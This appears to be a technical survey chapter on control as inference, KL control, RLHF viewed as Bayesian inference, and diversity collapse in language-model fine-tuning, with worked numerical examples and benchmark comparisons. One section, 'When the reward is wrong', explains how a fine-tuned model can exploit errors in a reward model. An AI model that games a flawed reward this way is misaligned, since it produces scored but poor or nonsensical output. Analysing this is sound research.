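The order in the table holds in general. Marginal MAP never gives a lower value than MAP or marginal inference with equal action priors, planning never gives a lower value than marginal MAP, and plain marginal inference never gives a lower value than planning. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove this by comparing the entropy terms. Marginal MAP and planning give the same value in the lottery because a plan and a policy are the same thing there.

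Of the types of inference that never overestimate the true value, marginal MAP gives the closest estimate. It would be the natural substitute for planning inference if it were not harder to compute. Planning inference chooses the last action after the state is known, so it can work backwards from the last step. Marginal MAP has to choose the whole plan before summing over the states, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

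Nevertheless, fixed plans are common in this literature. *Approximate Inference for Stochastic Planning in Factored Spaces* (Wu and Khardon, 2022) analyzes only these and notes that they cover most previous work. In practice, its agent takes the first action of its plan, observes the new state and plans again. The agent can then react to events, but it still chooses each action as if it could not react later.

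*Determinisation in hindsight*, another planning technique, makes the opposite mistake. It draws the results of all future chance events in advance, finds the best actions for each draw and averages the values. If the agent had to guess a coin toss before seeing it, this method would give a value of 1, although no real policy could earn more than 0.5 on average, because it chooses each guess as if the agent already knew the result.

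### When chance plays no part

In a deterministic environment, a fixed plan can do as well as a policy. The energy contains log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), which is minus infinity for impossible transitions, so Q must follow the true dynamics, and no uncertainty about the next state remains once the action is known. The planning entropy term is therefore zero, as it is in MAP inference. The mutual information is also zero for the best plan, since the agent can be in only one state at each step. MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference therefore give the same value and the same actions.

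Marginal inference can still choose badly. Suppose action A leads to a choice between rewards of 2 and 0, while action B leads to a choice between two rewards of 1.5. The best plan starts with A. At λ = 1, however, the weights after A add up to 8.4 and those after B to 9.0, so marginal inference favours B because B has more good continuations. This problem disappears if every sequence either succeeds or fails and failures have zero weight, because a first action then has a positive total only if some plan beginning with it reaches the goal.

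### λ as an attitude to gambles

At λ = 1, planning inference still takes the lottery, so changing the type of inference has not cured the optimism of control as inference. The cause is λ, which makes the agent maximise an *exponential utility*. It values an uncertain total reward R at

(1/λ) log E[exp(λR)].

Tolpin notes that this is also the objective of control as inference with optimality variables. The idea is much older than either framework, and *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) traces its use in Markov decision processes to Howard and Matheson in 1972. *RAPTOR* (2021), a paper on risk-sensitive planning, says that a positive parameter makes an agent seek variable rewards and a negative one makes it avoid them. When the parameter approaches zero, the value approaches the ordinary expected reward, as *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk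 Measures* (2025) also states.

The safe action is worth 1 at every λ, but the value of the lottery varies widely.

| λ | Value of the lottery | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.22 | Safe |
| Limit of 0 | 0.80 | Safe |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | Safe |
| 0.14 | 1.00 | Nearly indifferent |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | Lottery |
| 1 | 2.46 | Lottery |
| 10 | 3.84 | Lottery |

For small λ, the value is roughly the expected reward plus λ/2 times the variance, so the agent treats variability as a benefit. The switch at 0.14 depends on the units of reward, as the effect of β did. If all the rewards were ten times larger, the switch would happen at 0.014.

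The exponential form still lets an algorithm handle one time step at a time. According to *RAPTOR*, no other convex or concave utility satisfies a Bellman equation of this kind.

To see what happens as λ shrinks, one can rewrite the planning objective as

E_Q[total reward] − (1/λ) × (divergence of Q's dynamics from the true dynamics).

The divergence is a sum of KL divergences, one for the starting state and one for each transition. At λ = 1, the penalty for each nat of distortion is one unit of reward, which is small enough to make the lottery look attractive. At λ = 0.1, the penalty is ten units, and the best Q raises the chance of winning only from 0.2 to 0.27. As λ approaches 0, the penalty for any distortion becomes infinite, so Q has to use the true dynamics. Levine imposed this condition by restricting the family of distributions, and here it follows from the choice of λ.

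In the limit, the problem reduces to a *linear programme*, the maximisation of a sum subject to linear constraints. Its unknowns are the probabilities of being in each state and taking each action at each time. The constraints make the probability of arriving in a state equal the probability of acting from it at the next step. In the lottery, the programme assigns all the probability to the action worth 1 and none to the action worth 0.8. Solving such a programme is a standard way to maximise expected reward in an MDP.

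Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues also add a second parameter, α, which gives the agent α units of reward for each nat of entropy in its choice of action. Levine's exact posterior at inverse temperature β corresponds to λ = β and α = 1/β. His repaired version has the same α, but λ approaches zero. Raising β therefore makes both agents act less randomly, but it also makes the exact-posterior agent more willing to gamble. This is why that agent became certain to play the lottery while the other settled on the safe action.

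### Value belief propagation

*Value belief propagation* is their message-passing algorithm for planning inference. In an MDP whose states one can list, it needs one pass backwards in time and one pass forwards. If the only reward comes at the end and λ = 1, the steps are:

1. The backward message for each final state is exp(R).
2. At the step before, the score of an action is the average of the backward messages of the states it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities.
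3. The backward message for a state is the score of its best action. The algorithm repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches the start.
4. The forward messages begin with the starting probabilities and follow the best actions through the true dynamics.

The backward messages are values on an exponential scale, and the forward messages give the *occupancy*, the probability that an agent following the policy will be in each state at each time. The backward pass differs from the one in control as inference only in step 3, where it takes the maximum over actions instead of an average. In the coin game, the backward message is exp(1) for both sides of the coin, so the value of the game is 1.

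The algorithm is most useful when the state consists of many variables. Twenty computers, each either running or broken, have over a million joint states. In a *factored* MDP, each variable's next value depends on only a few current variables, known as its parents. If a computer's next status depends on its own status and that of two neighbours, its transition table has only 16 entries per action.

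To exploit this, the algorithm keeps a separate belief for each small group of variables and requires these beliefs to agree about any single variable the groups share. It then estimates the total entropy by adding up the entropies of the groups and subtracting what it counted twice. This is the *Bethe approximation*, which also underlies ordinary loopy belief propagation. The beliefs may agree about every shared variable even though no distribution over whole states could produce them all.

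The messages may never converge, or may converge to a poor solution. The updates also break down when the entropy term is exactly the planning one. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues therefore mix in a little of the marginal entropy, which amounts to giving the agent a small reward for random actions. They begin with ordinary belief propagation and gradually reduce the marginal share to 1 per cent. They also average new messages with old ones to help them converge, and they observed better solutions when the messages did.

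A second method avoids the convergence problem by dropping the part of the approximation that makes the optimisation hard. Standard software can solve the resulting problem, which is concave and becomes a linear programme as λ approaches zero. The answer is always an upper bound on the true value, but the bound can be loose.

Nuijten and Lukashchuk object that the number of variables is a misleading measure of how much computation this kind of planning takes, because the joint distributions it needs can be very large. The formula in the 2024 paper does account for the number of values each variable can take, and the amount of computation it gives grows exponentially with the number of parents. The method therefore saves a lot of computation when the network is sparsely connected, but little when every variable affects every other.

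### Five thousand synthetic problems

The first experiment used 5,000 small factored MDPs with random dynamics. Each had binary variables with two parents each, ran for four time steps, and gave a reward of 1 if a particular variable had the right value at the end. The researchers varied the randomness of the dynamics from none to the maximum. Because the problems were small, they could compute MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference exactly and compare the approximate methods with the true answers. They measured how well each method estimated the best achievable value and how good its recommended next action was.

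In highly random problems, value belief propagation beat all the other types of inference, even when those were computed exactly. The concave upper bounds also did better than exact marginal MAP, though not as well as value belief propagation. Approximating planning inference therefore worked better on these problems than computing a different type of inference exactly.

When there was little randomness, exact MAP and exact marginal MAP did better than value belief propagation. This agrees with the theory, since both types of inference are nearly equivalent to planning in such problems, and the main source of error is the Bethe approximation used by value belief propagation. Exact MAP and marginal MAP are generally intractable for large factored problems, but an idealised version of SOGBOFA, a planner that approximates marginal MAP, stayed close to the exact result.

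Inference methods that estimated values accurately usually chose good actions too. The exception was marginal inference with equal action priors. In nearly deterministic problems, it underestimated the value but still chose well, because its estimates were too low by about the same amount for every action, which preserved their ranking.

The single all-or-nothing reward also means that λ did not affect which policy was best. The experiment therefore compares how the methods handle chance and reactions to it, but not how risk-averse or risk-seeking they are.

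### A test of planning to react

The second experiment uses a problem in which an agent can choose how much it will need to react. There are six positions, and the agent must be at the goal position at the last of seven time steps. It controls a dial with settings from 0 to 5. With the dial at 5, an agent away from the goal can move exactly where it wants. At lower settings, a move is increasingly likely to land on the goal regardless of what the agent chose, and at 0 every move does.

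Finishing at the goal earns 1 if the dial is at 5 and 0.33 otherwise. The agent starts at the goal with the dial at 5, but any action from the goal sends the agent to a random other position, and so does turning the dial. The agent therefore cannot know at the start which move will bring it back to the goal.

Value belief propagation left the dial at 5, waited away from the goal, and moved there on the last step for a reward of 1. SOGBOFA used its first five actions to turn the dial down to 0 and earned 0.33. It replanned at every step, but always evaluated an action by the best fixed plan that could follow. By that measure, turning the dial down was worth losing two thirds of the reward, because it made the final move safe to choose in advance. A perfect MAP planner would average about 0.13.

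The researchers designed this problem to expose the weakness, and they note that more states and a longer horizon could make the gap arbitrarily large. The example proves that replanning does not fully make up for fixed plans, but it does not show that the gap is usually this large.

### Six planning-competition domains

The third experiment used six domains from the 2011 International Probabilistic Planning Competition, with ten problems each. The domains include directing elevators, managing traffic and keeping a network of computers running. Each problem lasts 40 steps, and the researchers averaged the reward over 30 simulations.

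Wu and Khardon had already used these 60 problems to compare approximations. Their results show that the approximation can matter as much as the type of inference. *Mean-field* inference, which treats all the variables as independent, did poorly in some domains, and in two of them it improved when they stopped it from updating its beliefs about states. They then designed a method that approximates only the distribution over actions and averages over the states by sampling. It performed about as well as SOGBOFA. Exponentiating the rewards helped the mean-field method in two domains but did not help the new method, so they concluded that the exponential had stabilised the optimisation and was not a better objective.

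Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues compared their methods with both of these, with SOGBOFA, the runner-up in the 2018 competition, and with ARollout, a simpler planner that approximates marginal inference with equal action priors.

| Domains | Randomness (0 to 1) | Value belief propagation against SOGBOFA |
|---|---|---|
| SysAdmin | 0.23 | Clearly better |
| Game of Life | 0.18 | Clearly better |
| Elevators | Below 0.05 | Equal or better on most problems |
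| Crossing Traffic, Skill Teaching, Traffic | Below 0.05 | Competitive |

Value belief propagation was the most consistent method, matching the best result in each domain. The linear programme did almost as well. ARollout was noticeably worse only in Elevators, a domain known for its difficult rewards. All six domains are less random than the synthetic problems in which value belief propagation had its largest lead, which limits how much it can outperform the other methods here.

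The comparison measures the quality of decisions but not their speed. Value belief propagation could use up to 150,000 rounds of messages for each decision. The researchers ran every method with look-aheads of four and nine steps and kept the better result for each problem, because looking further ahead sometimes made the estimates worse.

The rewards in these domains add up over time, so the correct objective is the limit as λ approaches zero. The messages often failed to converge when λ was exactly zero, so the researchers rescaled the rewards to a range of 1 and used λ = 0.3. In the lottery, whose rewards have a range of 4, this setting would correspond to λ = 0.075, which is low enough for the agent to take the safe action. The researchers later derived updates for the limit itself, with a small reward for random actions, and obtained similar results on the same problems.

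## Reward weighed against default behaviour: KL control and language model fine-tuning

An agent that wrongly assumes it can shift the odds of a lottery will gamble too often. If it can shift them, but incurs a penalty for doing so, the same calculation gives the right answer. *KL control* is a branch of control theory that assumes the agent can shift the odds in this way. The agent has a default way of behaving, and the penalty is proportional to the KL divergence of its behaviour from that default. Developers of language models use the same objective when they fine-tune a model for reward while keeping it close to the original.

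### Paying for better odds

*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) extends the problems Todorov introduced in 2006. It starts from *passive dynamics* p(s′ | s), the probabilities of the next state if the agent does nothing. In a maze or a network, this is usually a random walk. As in the earlier problems, the agent directly chooses new transition probabilities u(s′ | s) and incurs a penalty of KL(u || p). It cannot assign probability to transitions that p rules out, so it cannot jump straight to the goal.

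Todorov works with costs, but the problem is the same with rewards. For a single step, the agent maximises

E_u[R] − (1/β) KL(u || p).

Multiplying by β and writing out the averages gives

β E_u[R] − KL(u || p) = Σ u(s) log [p(s) exp(βR(s)) / u(s)].

The numerator is not a probability distribution, because it does not sum to 1. Dividing it by Z = Σ p(s) exp(βR(s)) makes it one. If u* is the result, the objective becomes

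log Z − KL(u || u*), where u*(s) = p(s) exp(βR(s)) / Z.

Only the KL term depends on u, and it reaches its minimum of zero when u = u*. The best distribution is therefore the default multiplied by the exponential of reward, then normalised. If the default is uniform, u* is the preference distribution C, and the penalty acts like the entropy bonus in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

Todorov's simplest example is a fair coin that the agent can bias. Heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. Leaving the coin alone costs 0.5 on average, and forcing tails every time costs log 2, or 0.69. The best choice is to reduce the probability of heads to 0.27, which costs an average of 0.27 for heads and 0.11 for the bias.

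In the lottery at β = 1, an agent that can change the odds of the draw in this way should raise its chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.93. Using the exact posterior in control as inference meant assuming the same increase, which was a mistake because the agent there could not influence the draw.

Matsubara, Gómez and Kappen (2014), in *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models*, write that KL control assumes that the agent sets the transition probabilities itself and that its costs consist of a cost for each state plus the KL divergence. Many problems do not meet these assumptions. Kappen and colleagues note that if a problem specifies the dynamics and the costs of actions in advance, there may be no default dynamics that give the costs this form.

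### A linear Bellman equation

Over several steps, the value of a state is its reward plus the best that the agent can do from there. At β = 1,

V(s) = R(s) + max over u of {E_u[V(s′)] − KL(u || p)}.

The part in braces is the one-step problem again, with V(s′) in place of R, so its maximum is log Σ p(s′ | s) exp(V(s′)). Todorov defines the *desirability* of a state as z(s) = exp(V(s)). Taking the exponential of both sides gives

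z(s) = exp(R(s)) × Σ p(s′ | s) z(s′).

With the maximisation gone, the unknown z values are only multiplied by known numbers and added together, which gives one linear equation for each state. After solving these equations, the agent finds its best transition probabilities by multiplying p(s′ | s) by z(s′) and normalising. This method solves a single linear system, whereas policy iteration solves one for every policy it tries.

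Todorov used the method to find shortest paths through a map of the internet with 190,914 routers and 609,066 links. The default was a random walk along the links, and each step before the destination had a cost of ρ. When ρ is large, the KL cost is relatively small, so the total cost divided by ρ approaches the length of the shortest path. With ρ = 40 and the results rounded down, the method found the correct length for every router, about five times faster than dynamic programming. It would have failed with a much larger ρ, because exp(−ρ) would have been too small for the computer to distinguish from zero.

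The method can also approximate ordinary MDPs. Todorov built a KL problem in which each action had the same cost and effects as in the original problem, solved it, and replaced each solution with the nearest available action. In a problem about when to repair a deteriorating machine, the resulting policy was 0.9 per cent worse than the best policy, while random actions were 64 per cent worse.

KL control also favours states from which several routes lead to the goal. If any of the default moves will do, the agent can keep to its default behaviour and incur no KL penalty. Todorov calls this a preference for error tolerance.

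### Hunters who must cooperate

Kappen and colleagues apply the same solution to whole trajectories. In one example, based on the *stag hunt* from game theory, hunters move around a grid and try to end up next to prey. A hare is worth 2 and takes one hunter to catch, while a stag is worth 10 and takes at least two. By default, each hunter wanders at random.

With two hunters on a grid of 25 cells, exact inference had the hunters go to separate hares at β = 0.1 and to the stag together at β = 10. (The paper uses λ for 1/β.) At β = 0.1, catching the stag multiplies the probability of an outcome by exp(1), or 2.7, and catching two hares by exp(0.4), or 1.5. The stag's advantage is too small to make up for how rarely two random walkers meet. At β = 10, the advantage is a factor of exp(60).

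Kappen and colleagues also tried ten hunters on 400 cells. Exact inference was impossible at that size, so they used belief propagation, which gave similar behaviour. At β = 10, the hunters cooperated except for those too far from a stag to reach it in time. In larger problems the switch from hares to stags became abrupt near β = 1, much like a phase transition. Belief propagation also needed more rounds as β rose and sometimes did not converge, so the more valuable cooperative behaviour was harder to compute.

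### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

The assumption that an agent can reshape probabilities fits language models well. A language model is a probability distribution over texts, and training changes that distribution directly. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers first train a *reward model* to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. They then fine-tune the language model π to maximise

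E_π[r] − (1/β) KL(π || π₀),

where r is the reward model's score for an answer and π₀ is the model before fine-tuning. This is one-step KL control with whole answers as the outcomes, so the optimum is

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(βr(x)) / Z.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret π₀ as a prior, exp(βr) as evidence about what people want, and π* as the posterior. (Their β is the reciprocal of the β used here.) Since maximising the objective is the same as minimising KL(π || π*), fine-tuning is a form of variational inference.

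For example, suppose the original model gives three answers to a question with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and their rewards are 1, 1 and 2.

| Answer | Reward | Original model | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 5 | Target at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.003 |
| Second | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| Third | 2 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.996 |

At β = 1, the extra unit of reward multiplies the odds of the third answer by only 2.7, so that answer remains rare. It becomes more likely than the other two combined once β exceeds log 99, about 4.6. The first answer stays 2.4 times as likely as the second at every β, because they have the same reward.

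Without the penalty, the best model gives only the third answer. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse* and emphasise that it would happen even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward function. They cite evidence of less fluent and less varied text in translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks. Even in translation, where the single best output might seem to be enough, they argue that a full distribution is useful because it also shows how uncertain the model is, and because a model's most probable output is often poor.

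Their account separates choosing the target distribution (modelling) from approximating it (inference). A developer who wants a chatbot never to swear could define the target as the original model with every text containing a swear word removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. This target has no exponential and no β. The developer can then decide separately how to approximate it. A bad result may come from a target that does not describe what people want or from a poor approximation to a good target, and these problems need different remedies.

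Korbak and colleagues go further and doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework for fine-tuning. They point out that reward maximisation degenerates without a divergence penalty, while some methods outside reinforcement learning work well by minimising a divergence. However, they acknowledge that one can rewrite the penalised objective as an expected reward by including the penalty in the reward. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), treats RLHF as a special case of matching a distribution.

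### Two directions of fitting

A developer who has chosen a target π* can measure the distance to it in two ways. *Reverse KL* is KL(π || π*), an average over the model's answers, and *forward KL* is KL(π* || π), an average over answers from the target. RLHF uses reverse KL because the model is easy to sample from and the target is difficult. Ordinary training on a fixed set of texts uses forward KL and treats the texts as samples from the target.

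Both have the same minimum if the model can represent the target exactly, but different minima if it can't. Suppose the target gives three answers probabilities of 0.495, 0.01 and 0.495, and the model can only produce a narrow distribution (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) or a uniform one.

| Model | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| Uniform | 0.91 | 0.36 |

Reverse KL selects the narrow model, which misses one of the two good answers but rarely gives the bad one. Forward KL selects the uniform model, which covers both good answers but gives the bad one a third of the time. Researchers therefore call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering".

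The direction of the KL divergence also affects how noisy training is. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares reverse and forward KL for training a student model to imitate a teacher. Once the student matches the teacher, the updates from reverse KL are exactly zero for every batch of samples, while those from forward KL still fluctuate around zero. When the two models are far apart, reverse KL can be much noisier, because the student may produce answers to which the teacher assigns extremely low probability.

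The divergence from the target is different from the penalty for leaving the original model, though the two are easy to confuse. Replacing the usual penalty with KL(π₀ || π), in the hope that the model will cover more answers, changes the target. The direction of the penalty does not by itself determine how diverse the answers will be. For the three answers in the earlier example, a formula from Huang and colleagues gives probabilities of 0.14, 0.06 and 0.80 at β = 5, which is less even than the 0.28, 0.12 and 0.60 from the usual penalty. At β = 10 the replacement penalty gives the more even distribution, with 0.90 on the third answer instead of 0.996.

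### Diversity lost to the target

Developers often train models on problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics. They measure *pass@1*, the chance that a single attempt is correct, and *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes how this training often raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k. The model becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve but loses some of the approaches that occasionally solved others.

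According to GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, much of this loss is already in the target. For any two answers a and b,

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π₀(a) / π₀(b)] × exp(β(r(a) − r(b))).

This causes two problems that would make the model narrow even if the optimiser reached the target perfectly. First, small differences in reward become large differences in probability when the penalty is weak. A penalty coefficient of 0.001 corresponds to β = 1,000, so a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by exp(10), or about 22,000. Second, equally rewarded answers keep their original ratio of probabilities, so no value of β makes a rare correct answer as likely as a common one.

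This seems to conflict with *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which includes a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. But the proof guarantees only that every answer the original model might give keeps a probability above zero. In the example at β = 10, the first two answers together have probability 0.0045, so a user would probably never see them.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the target by raising the rewards of good answers that the original model rarely gives. Their method, *mode anchored reward augmentation*, compares each good answer with another that the original model often gives. In the example at β = 5, adding (1/5) log(0.70 / 0.29), or 0.18, to the second answer's reward would make it as likely as the first. They report that, with either direction of the penalty, the method made the outputs of language models and molecule-design models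 more diverse without reducing quality.

### Diversity lost in training

Trained models may also lose diversity among equally rewarded answers, which the target cannot explain. Without a penalty, every way of dividing probability among the best answers is optimal, so the details of training determine the division.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study how this happens. In their idealised model of training, the log of the odds between answers i and j changes at the rate

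pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where p is an answer's probability and a is its *advantage*, the amount by which its reward exceeds the model's average. Suppose two correct answers with reward 1 have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and a wrong answer with reward 0 has 0.1. The average reward is 0.9, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.1. The log odds then move in favour of the more common answer at a rate of 0.03. As that answer becomes more common, its lead in the updates grows.

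Sinha and colleagues conclude that this feedback makes collapse inevitable. Their equation also implies that the drift slows as the model improves, because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks towards zero as wrong answers become rare. The amount of diversity lost in a real training run therefore depends partly on when training stops.

Their remedy is to divide each reward by the answer's frequency in the current batch. At the stable result, each answer's probability is proportional to its reward, whatever the original model preferred. In the three-answer example, the probabilities would be 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. On grids with several equally good regions, they compared this correction with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a standard method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. On a two-dimensional grid, the distance from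 the intended distribution was 0.003 with the correction and 0.028 without it. GRPO put most of the probability on one region, despite an entropy bonus. In four dimensions the gap was much smaller, with distances of 0.00037 and 0.00052.

Huang and colleagues identify another cause, which does not depend on reward. They prove that an ideal update with right-or-wrong rewards leaves the distribution among correct answers unchanged. But real updates use a limited number of samples, and the random errors accumulate. Under certain conditions, a model that repeatedly trains on its own answers, all with the same reward, loses entropy on average even though its expected update is zero. Genetic drift similarly removes variants from a small population without natural selection. When they gave every answer a reward of −1, which should discourage common answers most, entropy still fell on average.

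They warn that a fall in total entropy does not always mean a loss of useful diversity. Wrong answers are usually more varied than correct ones, so a model's answers become less varied as it makes fewer mistakes, even if its correct answers stay as diverse as before. Their alternative penalises only changes in the distribution among correct answers. When they trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, this penalty allowed higher accuracy than an ordinary KL penalty that preserved about as much diversity. Models trained without a penalty did best on problems similar to the training set but collapsed on a much harder set.

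The ordinary penalty can preserve only the diversity that the original model has. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares a penalty coefficient of 0.3 (β of about 3.3) with a method that replays correct solutions found earlier in training.

| Task | Diversity with KL penalty | Diversity with replay | Pass@8 with KL penalty | Pass@8 with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
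| PantryPlan | 0.931 | 0.557 | 0.825 | 0.797 |
| MathIR | 0.099 | 0.039 | 0.207 | 0.816 |

In PantryPlan, the original model already had a diversity score of 0.91, and the penalty kept the fine-tuned model close to the original without reducing accuracy. In MathIR, the penalty increased diversity slightly but eliminated most of the correct answers. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) likewise finds that a penalty helps when the original model is reasonably capable but can stop a weak one from learning.

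### Training to match a reward-shaped distribution

Some researchers make the target distribution an explicit part of training. In *FlowRL* (2025), Zhu, Cheng and colleagues use the same target as RLHF, π₀(x) exp(βr(x)) / Z, but a different loss:

(log Z + log π(x) − βr(x) − log π₀(x))².

This *trajectory balance* loss comes from generative flow networks, a family of models that sample objects in proportion to a reward. The loss is zero for every answer only when the model matches the target. Z is a sum over all possible answers, too many to compute directly, so a small neural network learns to estimate it. Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss's expected gradient is equivalent to that of reverse KL.

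The FlowRL paper compares its method with GRPO and with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), another standard method, on six mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy is averaged over 16 sampled answers to each problem.

| Qwen2.5 base model | PPO | GRPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 32.0% | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| 32 billion parameters | 43.3% | 38.3% | 48.4% |

FlowRL also did best on three programming benchmarks. When another language model rated the variety of solutions to competition problems, FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO. But these results do not isolate the effect of the target, because FlowRL also reweights answers from slightly older versions of the model. Without this step, the 7-billion-parameter model dropped to 26.7 per cent, below both rival methods.

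The target FlowRL used in practice also differs from the one above. Long answers made training unstable, so Zhu and colleagues divided the log probabilities by the number of tokens. The loss is then zero only when log(π(x) / π₀(x)) equals the answer's length times (βr(x) − log Z). The same difference in reward therefore changes the target far more for answers of a thousand tokens than for answers of ten. With β = 15, the target for long answers puts nearly all its probability on those with the highest reward, so the diversity it can preserve is mainly among answers that score equally well.

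Later work disagrees about how well FlowRL avoids collapse. FlowRL concentrated on a single region of Sinha and colleagues' two-dimensional grid, as GRPO did. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the weakness to reverse KL and adds a loss that compares the probabilities of a group of sampled answers with the probabilities their rewards imply. *GFlowRL* (2026) instead attributes it to the network that estimates Z, which starts from random values while the language model needs only modest changes. Estimating Z from the current batch of answers worked at least as well as FlowRL where FlowRL converged, and it made training converge in some noisier tasks where FlowRL had failed.

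Changing the divergence may not be enough either, as *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that both directions of the KL penalty can fail to preserve several strategies. With reverse KL, the model settles into a Boltzmann distribution with the exponential gaps that GX-Chen and colleagues describe, and with forward KL, very large rewards can overwhelm the penalty.

### Sampling without further training

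A developer can also sample from the target without changing the model. Korbak and colleagues point out that methods that alter how a model generates text correspond to sampling algorithms in Bayesian statistics. The simplest is *rejection sampling*, which discards unacceptable answers and generates new ones.

To sample from π*, one can draw an answer from the original model and keep it with probability exp(β(r − r_max)), where r_max is the highest possible reward. In the three-answer example at β = 5, this keeps the third answer every time it is drawn and each of the others with probability 0.0067. The kept answers follow π* exactly, with probabilities of 0.28, 0.12 and 0.60.

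The disadvantage of rejection sampling is that each accepted answer can take many draws, on average 2.7 at β = 1 and 60 at β = 5. The average approaches 100 as β grows, because the best answer appears once in every hundred draws. Rejection sampling must repeat these draws for every question, whereas fine-tuning does most of its computation once. It avoids the loss of diversity that occurs in training, but retains any flaw in the target.

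### When the reward is wrong

Reward models make mistakes, and a language model trained against one can learn to exploit them. Suppose a fourth answer is nonsense and has an original probability of 0.0001, but the reward model gives it a score of 4. Its probability under the target is only 0.002 at β = 1, but rises to 0.99 at β = 5.

The KL penalty therefore limits the effect of an error without detecting it. If the reward of an answer is too high by ε, its odds against any correctly scored answer are too high by a factor of exp(βε). The penalty protects most against strange text that the original model would almost never write, and much less against plausible mistakes. If the second answer in the original example is false but receives a reward of 2 instead of 1, its probability at β = 5 rises from 0.12 to 0.95. A better optimiser would not correct this, because the error is in the target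 distribution itself.

The correct reward is also not always clear. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which the workers comparing texts agreed with each other 68 and 72 per cent of the time. In two studies, the workers agreed with the researchers 77 and 63 per cent of the time. Many of these workers came from only one or two parts of the world, so their preferences may not represent those of other users.

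Lowering β reduces the influence of such errors, but also of correct judgments. At β = 1, the nonsense answer is very unlikely, but the best genuine answer still has a probability of only 0.03.

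## When the rewards are unknown: a bandit with one untested action

The planners described so far treat rewards as given numbers, even when a flawed reward model supplies them. An agent that learns by trial and error does not have these numbers at the start, so it has to decide which actions are worth testing. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue that control as inference can make this decision very badly. Their main example is a small *bandit*, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among the same actions and its situation stays the same between rounds.

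The bandit has N actions, each with a fixed reward. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 or −2, but the agent does not know which. The remaining actions give 1 − ε, slightly less than action 1.

### One trial is enough

The best strategy is to try action 2 once. If it gives a reward of 2, the agent keeps choosing it, and if it gives −2, the agent switches to action 1 for good. *Regret* is the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the environment from the start. This strategy has no regret if action 2 gives 2, and a regret of 3 if it gives −2, the difference between 1 and −2. No deterministic strategy has a lower worst-case regret over more than three rounds, because an agent that never tries action 2 may lose 1 in every round. If the two cases are equally likely, the average regret is 1.5.

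### Why exponentiated rewards discourage the trial

Control as inference needs a number for each reward, and practical algorithms use the agent's current estimate of the average reward. At even odds, the estimate for action 2 is 0. The soft policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × estimate).

With 100 actions, ε = 0.1 and β = 1, the weights are 1 for action 2, 2.72 for action 1 and 2.46 for each of the other 98. They add up to about 245, so the agent tries action 2 with a probability of about 0.4 per cent per round. If action 2 has a reward of 2, the agent goes about 244 rounds on average before finding out, and in each of them it gets at least 1 less than action 2 would have given.

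Changing β does not solve the problem:

| β | Chance per round of trying action 2 | Chance per round of choosing it once the agent knows it pays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 71% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 99.8% |

A low β gives the agent some chance of discovering the best action but little ability to use the discovery, while a high β does the opposite. O'Donoghue and colleagues report that even with the best β, regret grows in proportion to the number of actions.

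### A posterior that is not a belief

In control as inference, the soft policy is supposed to be a posterior distribution over which actions are optimal. The agent believes that actions 1 and 2 each have a probability of 0.5 of being the best, and that the other 98 have no chance, since action 1 always gives a higher reward. But at β = 1, the soft policy gives those 98 actions a combined probability of 98 per cent.

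The discrepancy arises because the formula contains only rewards and an assumed success, not the agent's uncertainty about the rewards. An action the agent has tried a thousand times, always receiving 0, gets the same weight as an untested action that might give a reward of 2 or −2. New data can change the estimated averages, but the policy does not depend on how much data supports them.

In *Thompson sampling*, a method from 1933, the agent draws one possible environment at random according to its beliefs, acts as if it were the real one, and updates its beliefs with the result. In the bandit, the agent tries action 2 with probability one half in each round until it has done so. If action 2 pays 2, the agent passes it up once on average before trying it, for a regret of 1. If action 2 pays −2, the regret is 3. The average regret is therefore 2, which is slightly worse than the best strategy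 and does not depend on the number of inferior actions.

### K-learning

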